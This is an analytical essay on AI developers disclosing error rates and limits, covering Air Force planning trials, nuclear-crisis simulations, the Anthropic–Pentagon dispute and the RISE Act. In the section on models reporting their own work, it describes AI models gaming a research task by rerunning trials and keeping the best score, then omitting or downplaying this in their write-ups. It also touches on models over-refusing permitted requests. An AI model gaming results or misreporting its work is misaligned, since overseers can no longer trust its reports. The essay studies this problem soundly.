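Suppose a company wants to know whether AI advice raises the share of its acquisitions that succeed from 50% to 60%. It would need about 390 acquisitions with the advice and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At ten acquisitions a year, this would take 78 years. It might also take five years to tell whether each acquisition had worked, and the developer would have replaced the model by then.

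Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If an AI system predicts an attack and the army reinforces the border, there may be no attack. The prediction may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy. The army can't tell which, because it can't observe what would have happened without the reinforcements.

Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as whether experts think a plan would work, how well people forecast near-term events, or what models do in a simulated crisis. A developer can disclose these results, but none of them measures how often its advice leads to bad outcomes.

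### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that the tools were seven times as fast as people and made no more mistakes. One colonel said in MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that machine support could also "improve decision quality".

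In DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that would choose the best available weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being chosen for cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

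The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favorable and described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because human battle managers also write plans that don't work. But the release omits the human accuracy figure, so a buyer can't tell from this comparison how accurate the software is. The release does include a figure for one tool, whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and adds that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

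Speed makes a 30% error rate harder to manage. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, 1,800 of every 6,000 would be unusable, and no staff could find them all by reading. Claude's example is more useful to an officer than either percentage because anyone who knows about it can check the weapon's sensor against the weather forecast.

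The DASH 3 experiment in September 2025 covered broader problems, such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the Air Force judged 97% of the best AI tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiments, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read them. None of the six companies'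 tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

The 97% is also the best score among seven teams, and a top score picked after the event tends to overstate how good the tool is. If seven tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85% chance of being valid, the best tool would score about 93% on average by luck alone. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans, so it is hard to tell how much luck contributed to the 97%. The gap between 48% and 97% is probably too large for luck to explain, but a buyer should expect a score below 97% next time.

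A more serious gap is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The known error from DASH 2 involved weather, and a tool could have reached 97% in DASH 3 without fixing it. The Air Force disclosed this limitation, but a buyer who heard only the percentage would not know about it.

The published figures also don't cover how often officers caught the tools' bad plans. Henley reports that officers' trust in the tools grew during DASH 3, but that is little evidence of how often they caught errors. Later experiments have not filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked several companies' tools together, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes an officer whose team completed five or six tasks in the time it used to need for one. The article doesn't report what share of the plans were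 viable. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes workload and how well the software fitted together in the next sprint, but also omits the share of viable plans.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

Business forecasts are easier to score when the outcome is known soon. In an experiment reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, researchers showed more than 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the chip company Nvidia's share price and asked them to predict the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to talk in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without speaking to anyone, after which everybody made a second forecast (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

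Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the peer group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while those who talked to peers became less likely to do so.

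The shift towards optimism is a firmer result than the finding on accuracy, which depends on how one company's shares moved. If Nvidia had risen faster than the participants expected, the same shift would have made the ChatGPT group more accurate. Decimals are also a rough measure of confidence, since a participant may have copied a figure from the screen. A better test would ask participants for a price range and count how often the actual price fell inside it.

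The design also can't separate the harm of ChatGPT from the benefit of conversation, because no group both used ChatGPT and had a conversation, or did neither. The version of ChatGPT in the study had no current market data. A developer could have disclosed that, and an executive could then have looked up the news.

A developer can also disclose the direction in which its model tends to err, even if it has no error rate for business decisions. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts extend recent trends in share returns, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. This tendency was hard to remove. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow. A finance director who knew this could ask for the case against the trend before reading the forecast.

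### What a simulated crisis can show

Researchers test chatbots in simulated nuclear crises because a real crisis can't be staged for a test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, which didn't have to match their actions.

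The results differed sharply depending on whether a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. The number of games is small, but a developer that had tested only games without a deadline would have badly misdescribed its model. None of the models chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

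Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and collected many more answers. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a particular country, repeating every question five times with the options in a new order. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of each model's answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Seven of the eight models made this recommendation most often when advising North Korea.

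The researchers set no correct answers, so they could not say whether 8% was better than 23%, or whether North Korea should receive different advice. They could still measure consistency. A model gave the same recommendation all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. A planner who asks once may therefore see only one of several answers the model would give, and can easily check by asking again.

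Simulations can reveal that kind of instability and whether a deadline or a change of country alters the advice, but not how often following the advice would end badly. In Payne's games the models also made the decisions, whereas a real adviser has to persuade an official who may refuse. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Both studies used models older than the best ones on sale in December 2026, so their percentages are weak evidence of how current products behave. A developer could rerun either test on each new version.

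### When the model reports on its own work

Planning is open-ended, so a user often has little to go on except the model's account of what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested how far to trust such accounts. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training AI models, and gave each up to 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers could measure the results against a successful method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

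Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training and excluded gains from outside the rules. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs, whose results vary by chance, and using the best result. Both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable mentioned the repeats in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented existing ideas as largely new.

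A manager reading either write-up would have thought the project had gone well. The researchers found out otherwise because they had records of every run and a known result to compare against. Someone reading an AI-written business strategy usually has neither. A developer that knows of this tendency should disclose it and advise customers to ask for all the attempts, including the failures.

This was a single task. Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. Astra scored highest with a method based partly on that paper, but didn't mention the paper. Neither model fully solved the task.

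Other tests suggest that the best models remain weak at open-ended work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard expected of an employee. These were a research group's tasks, so the 65% score does not measure how well models make military plans. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the gaps in Fable 5.2 are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors, so developers may also find them harder to explain.

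### Are human planners any better?

A general or a chief executive could fairly object that human advice comes with no error rate either. Staff officers and consultants make mistakes, and few organisations record how often. On this view, it is unfair to demand figures from an AI developer that nobody demands from human advisers, and the AI should be judged on whether it does better than the people it would advise or replace.

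The evidence partly supports this objection. The battle managers in DASH 3 produced viable plans less than half the time. Chen, Green and colleagues found that the models' habit of extrapolating resembles a human one. GPT-4o, now an old model, beat human decision-makers on many business measures in a University of Cambridge experiment described in heise online's *AI as boss*, though it coped badly with unexpected events. An air force that rejected every imperfect tool might well end up with worse plans.

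But this argument is about whether to use AI, and a buyer can't compare AI with human planners without knowing the AI's limits. If GPT-4o does better than people in a normal year and worse in a market shock, a company should use it only in normal years, but it can't know that from the average result alone. An organisation also learns over the years which of its officers is careless about weather, and it hasn't had time to learn that about software it bought last month. And when every headquarters uses the same tool, they may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human planners' mistakes are more varied.

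An AI tool's performance should be compared with that of people working without it, and the comparison should cover people using the tool as well as the tool alone. DASH is valuable partly because the Air Force measured its own staff.

### How to say "not tested"

A developer with no error rate to report should still have a duty to tell buyers that it has not tested its AI for the use it is sold for. Buyers tend to assume that someone has done this testing, and they have no reason to stop assuming it if the developer says nothing. The developer already knows which tests it ran, so telling them takes very little extra work.

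Every product has endless untested uses, and a list of them all would be another general disclaimer. A developer can keep the list short by including only uses that it advertises or knows its customers have in mind, and only conditions that could plausibly change the result, such as weather for a tool that chooses weapons.

A developer should run the tests that an advertised use plainly calls for, even if it discloses that it hasn't run them. For example, it should test a tool that chooses weapons in simulations that include clouds. Disclosing that a tool is untested is enough only when a test is impractical, as with a real war, or when the customer's use goes beyond what the developer offers.

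Suppose the company behind the 97% tool sold it to an air force for use alongside its planners, with no further tests so far. It could write:

> In one exercise, the Air Force judged 97% of this tool's plans viable. Our staff had reformatted all the data beforehand, and we have not tried the tool on raw data. The simulation did not fully include weather. Other tools have chosen infrared weapons for cloudy conditions, and we do not yet know whether ours does, but we will test this before the next version. Nobody has measured how often the tool's plans succeed against an enemy who reacts, and we know of no practical way to do so. Until we report the weather results, we recommend checking each weapon's sensor against the forecast before approving a plan.

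The buyer can wait for the weather results or run that test itself, but it has to decide, without a success rate against a real enemy, how much should ever depend on the tool.

Some readers will take such a statement more seriously than others, as the West Point cadets did compared with the public. The instruction to check the sensor therefore matters, because an officer can follow it without judging how reliable the tool is.

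The developer also has to update the statement as evidence arrives. Once officers start reporting that the AI chooses infrared weapons for cloudy days, the developer knows of a failure mode and can no longer truthfully say "we do not yet know."

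## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a developer tells a customer its model is not ready

A developer that thinks its system is unfit for a task can say so and let the customer decide, or it can forbid the task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also refused to sign a contract that would have let the Pentagon use Claude in them. The Pentagon then labelled the company a national security risk. Two courts have reached opposite results on that label, and neither decided whether Anthropic was right about its model.

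### From cooperation to an ultimatum

The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The work included intelligence analysis, cyber operations and operational planning, where errors are hard to count.

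The Pentagon seemed satisfied with Anthropic. One of its agencies gave the company a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic in turn relaxed its usual rules for these customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it always kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

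In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the matter by email and exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes these talks as respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

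The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

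### A warning, a ban and a moral objection

In his refusal of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted partly autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

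Anthropic was disclosing a limit on what its model could do. Tests could prove the claim wrong, and the disclosure by itself did not restrict what the Pentagon could do.

A contract that forbids autonomous weapons bars the Pentagon from using Claude in one, even if the Pentagon's own tests go extremely well. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this ban and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

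Amodei's main objection to mass domestic surveillance was moral, and he called it "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. This objection would grow stronger if Claude became better at combining such records. Anthropic also had a technical concern, according to Lin's account of the emails, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A developer can measure how often this kind of failure happens.

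These claims differ in how much they depend on the model's flaws. The objection to surveillance would remain even if the model were perfect, while the objection to weapons would mostly disappear, although Amodei also argued that weapons needed human oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist.

Anthropic did little to separate its technical warning from its political objections. Its usage policy described forbidden uses as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", which suits the weapons ban much better than the surveillance ban. Anthropic also defended both bans as essential to the company's founding purpose. That made it easier for Hegseth to dismiss the whole position, including the technical warning, as "ideological whims". A developer with both kinds of objection would do better to put them in separate documents, so that a general who rejects its politics still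 has a reason to read its test results.

### The evidence behind the warning

Lin writes that Amodei based his warnings to the Pentagon on Claude's training and testing. In an email of 15 January, Amodei explained Anthropic's proposed safeguards in detail and said they came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But neither Lin's order nor Amodei's public statement gives an error rate for choosing targets, and the order describes no test of how well Claude does this.

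"Not reliable enough" is hard to act on without figures, because an officer who receives only that conclusion can't check the measurement behind it or judge whether the error rate is acceptable. Suppose tests showed that Claude mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one once in 200 sightings. If a weapon using it assessed 10,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out about 50 of them as targets. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to measure the error rate, but they have no special authority on how many such errors are acceptable. That depends on the laws of war, how often soldiers make the same mistake, and what happens if nobody fires.

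Anthropic could reply that publishing its model's weaknesses would help an enemy exploit them. That is a good reason to be vague in public, but not in private, since the company had clearance to support classified projects. It could also say that it can't test Claude inside a weapon because it doesn't build weapons. The honest disclosure would then be that Claude has not been tested in a weapon and is unreliable on specific related tasks, along with the results for those tasks.

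The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before putting it into use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. However, Lin mentions no Pentagon test of Claude as part of an autonomous weapon. The favourable feedback Anthropic had received from government customers is little evidence of how Claude would perform in one, because its contracts had always banned that use.

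The joint research Amodei offered could have combined Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail with the Pentagon's knowledge of the conditions in which it might use them.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth started from the view that commanders decide which risks to take in war, within limits set by law. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

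Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and most people would not want a software company to make them. That is a convincing reason to let the Pentagon decide how much risk is acceptable, but a commander's authority doesn't change how large the risk is, such as how often a model misidentifies a vehicle.

The Pentagon's second complaint was that Anthropic wanted a veto. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts can be true. An offer to consider exceptions gives the customer more flexibility than a flat ban, but it still makes military action depend on a company's consent, which a crew under missile attack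 has no time to request.

A third complaint arose after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *Bot Mutiny's Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's view that the executive had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use of Claude.

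Lin notes that the government's evidence doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or the morality of the operation. An armed force should want to hear at once that a model may be failing at its task, but moral doubts from a supplier during an operation look like interference. A developer's staff should therefore make clear which kind of concern they are raising.

The Pentagon also feared that a restricted model might fail at a critical moment. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled in its favour, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A contract term can't cause such a shutdown. Anthropic also cannot alter or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, according to evidence the government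 did not rebut.

A model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse a legitimate one. Something similar had already happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon used different models, but the concern is legitimate.

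Unexpected refusals are also a reason for more disclosure, because to an officer who needs an answer, they are as much a failure as wrong answers. A developer should tell a military customer which kinds of request each version tends to refuse and how often it refuses permitted ones. The Pentagon could then test for refusals before installing the model, though no test will cover every request that might come up in a war.

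### Vendors that "never raised" the issue

According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that "have never raised" such concerns and would never have a veto over it. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

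The other vendors' silence is poor evidence that their models are more reliable. Amodei's warning was about frontier AI in general, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The other vendors may have agreed with the warning but left the decision to the Pentagon. They may have told other officials about weaknesses, or never tested for them. Hegseth's remark is consistent with all of these.

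The episode is more informative about incentives. Hegseth counted it in the other vendors' favour that they had not complained, so a vendor that wanted the contract had a reason to stay quiet. Speaking up could also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

But these losses followed both a warning and a refusal, and it is hard to know which one other companies will learn to avoid. The Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and Hegseth did not seem angry about the technical concern. A vendor that privately reported a weakness and then signed the contract might have avoided these losses. If companies draw that lesson, they could become more willing to sign and still be willing to warn.

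Developers may also become less candid, because a company that warns its customer in writing and then supplies the product anyway has created a record that will look terrible if civilians die. Staff may feel that they can't raise concerns. In March, Techdirt quoted a partial transcript, obtained by CNBC, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees "You don't get to weigh in on that", referring to recent US military action. Altman was talking about whether such operations were right, not whether a model works. An engineer who finds a weakness in how a model identifies targets does need to weigh in, and the company should make sure its staff know that. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures could chill professional debate about the risks.

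### Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting.

She reasoned in part that the government's behaviour didn't fit its stated fear. The case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Under Pentagon rules, the risk assessment should have come from the department's intelligence under secretary. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. When Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Meanwhile, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in other sensitive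 work.

Lin also decided that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the first of the two laws, a 2010 measure known as section 3252. That law's definition covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not openly stated contract terms. She set aside the designation under that law and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic and choose another supplier.

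### The appeals court's ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review such designations. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges traced the dispute to a refusal by Anthropic, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

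| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does an open restriction count as a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions were no defence. Nor could Anthropic rely on its inability to interfere with a model already in use, because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't use old versions indefinitely. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining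 every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, but the majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the older law.

Henderson argued that "manipulate" should be read more narrowly because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", which describe deliberate and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

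Henderson's distinction makes sense for disclosure, because the Pentagon has to know about a restriction before it can reject the contract over it, buy a second system or plan around the gap. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's openness about its restrictions doesn't affect whether it is a risk. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could in principle apply to any of them. It gives developers no legal reason to be frank about those refusals and might even encourage them to be vague.

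The majority's reasoning seems less threatening to a developer that only warns, because telling a customer that a model makes too many errors doesn't manipulate the model or deny its use to anyone. But no court has ruled on such a case, and on Lin's view of the facts, the government punished Anthropic mainly for what it said in public. A cautious developer might conclude that it is safer to report weaknesses privately. A private report could still inform the Pentagon, but not Congress, allied armed forces or the public.

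### After the ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling and argues that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

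The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's reason is that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are few to base a prediction on. For now the second designation stands, and MeriTalk reported in April that it prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

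### The question nobody answered

Neither court decided whether Claude, or any other frontier model, was reliable enough for a fully autonomous weapon. Lin recorded Anthropic's view on this but had to decide only whether the government had acted lawfully. The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the Pentagon could treat the company's restrictions as a security risk. A final victory for either side would therefore not be evidence of how reliable the models are.

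Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Katsas said there was still a concern that the model was "unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They suggested that this helped to justify the supply-risk designation. Anthropic had been telling the Pentagon much the same about the model's unpredictability. If unpredictability is the danger, replacing Claude with another frontier model won't remove it, since the government has conceded that the others are black boxes too.

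The Pentagon will need error rates for the next model it buys, either from its own tests or from the supplier. Neither ruling requires the supplier to provide them, but a contractor that hides a known danger from the government may lose a legal defence if injured people sue.

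## The RISE Act: immunity for developers who disclose limits

US law already offers military contractors a legal defence in return for candour. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a similar bargain for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. Under her bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, nobody could sue a developer over its product's errors if it had published certain documents and described the product's known limits. The bill makes exceptions for serious misconduct and for late updates.

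The American Institute of Physics page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026, and there is no sign of a vote since. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025. It will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, when Lummis, who did not seek another term, leaves the Senate. The idea could outlast the bill, because few other proposals directly reward developers for disclosing capability limits.

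### Who and what the bill covers

The immunity applies when a "learned professional" uses the product while serving a client. A learned professional has specialised training and an official licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgement when using tools. Doctors, lawyers and engineers would qualify. Intelligence analysts, battle managers and chief executives normally need no licence, so among the institutional users considered so far, the bill mainly concerns hospitals.

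The reference to independent judgement can be read in two ways, which could cause arguments in court. Many trained doctors followed wrong AI advice in the trials. A patient could argue that a doctor who simply accepted the software's answer exercised no independent judgement, so the developer has no immunity. The developer would reply that the definition describes the profession, not what one doctor did in a particular case.

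The bill defines "developer" broadly, to include a company that trains a model, modifies it or sells it under its own name. OpenAI and Nabla would probably both have counted as developers of Nabla's note-writing software, and each would have needed its own documents to be safe from lawsuits. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own records might become a developer too.

An "error" includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and a failure to do something the product claims or implies it can do. The immunity therefore covers foreseeable harm, which is the core of an ordinary negligence claim. It also covers claims by people who are not clients. If an engineer relied on faulty AI calculations to design a bridge and it fell on a passer-by, the passer-by could not sue the developer.

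### What the developer would have to publish

The developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. One is a model card covering training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It would have to be at least as rigorous as the cards of industry peers. This standard is easy to meet, because the only warning in many cards is that a model "may generate harmful content". Following common practice was no excuse in the tugboat case, but under the RISE Act it would be much closer to a full defence.

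The other document is a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. These include the hidden text it receives before a user's question, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rated its answers. The developer may black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction. A doctor would learn more from an error rate, but a researcher might discover from the specification that raters were told to reward confident answers. A small company that builds on someone else's model may not have the raters' instructions, so its immunity could depend on what its supplier publishes.

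The developer must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous documentation" of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. This is the most useful part for a hospital, but unlike the Pieces settlement, the requirement covers only what the developer knows. A developer that never tested its software on dialysis patients would have nothing to disclose about them and would keep its immunity.

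The developer would lose its immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would still be immune. The bill also would not affect state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

### A dosing error discovered on day 0

Suppose hospital software recommends twice the safe dose of a blood thinner for patients on dialysis. The developer discovers the error on day 0. The bill gives the developer 30 days from discovering a "new and material failure mode" to update its documents, but it misses the deadline. On day 40 a doctor follows the recommendation and the patient bleeds badly.

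Missing the deadline does not by itself end the developer's immunity. The harm must also occur after the deadline, as it did here, and the missing update must be its "proximate" cause, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. If the hospital's pharmacist reads every update and would have blocked the dose, the patient can probably sue. If nobody at the hospital ever opened the model card, the developer can argue that an update would have changed nothing, and it can cite ONC's claim that clinicians rarely read such cards.

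| When the patient is harmed | What the developer did | Is the developer immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | No update yet | Probably, unless its silence was reckless |
| Day 40 | Clear update on day 25 | Yes |
| Day 40 | No update, and the hospital would have acted on one | No |
| Day 40 | No update, and the hospital would have ignored one | Probably |

Even if the developer loses its immunity, the patient still has to win an ordinary lawsuit.

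The day 20 case is the most troubling. If the software makes this recommendation ten times a day across all its hospitals, it will do so 300 times before the deadline. The patient could argue that staying silent about a potentially fatal error was reckless, and could also point out that immunity requires documentation of "known limitations" and the developer had known of this one since day 0. The developer would answer that this reading makes the 30-day period meaningless.

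It is also unclear whether the update deadline applies to the documentation for professionals, which doctors need most. The update rule refers to documents "as described in subsection (a)(1)", which lists the model card and the specification, but the documentation for professionals is in the paragraph after that.

The same 30-day deadline applies when a developer releases a new version, so doctors could spend a month using a new model with the old model's documents. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, advised Lummis's office and tentatively endorsed the bill, but the group's Daniel Kokotajlo warned that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). A developer that finds a dosing error could email its customers the same day and switch off the faulty recommendation. The bill would be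 better if it required developers to warn customers promptly and allowed the 30 days only for rewriting the formal documents.

### Failure to warn under existing law

Without the RISE Act, the patient harmed on day 20 could sue for failure to warn, and no fixed grace period would protect the developer. A jury would ask whether a reasonable company would have told hospitals sooner, and whether the developer should have found the error before day 0.

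Existing law can also require more than a warning. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling, *Lance v. Wyeth*, about a diet drug. The court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. Under the RISE Act, a developer could keep selling a product it should have withdrawn and remain immune, as long as it described the dangers it knew about and didn't act recklessly.

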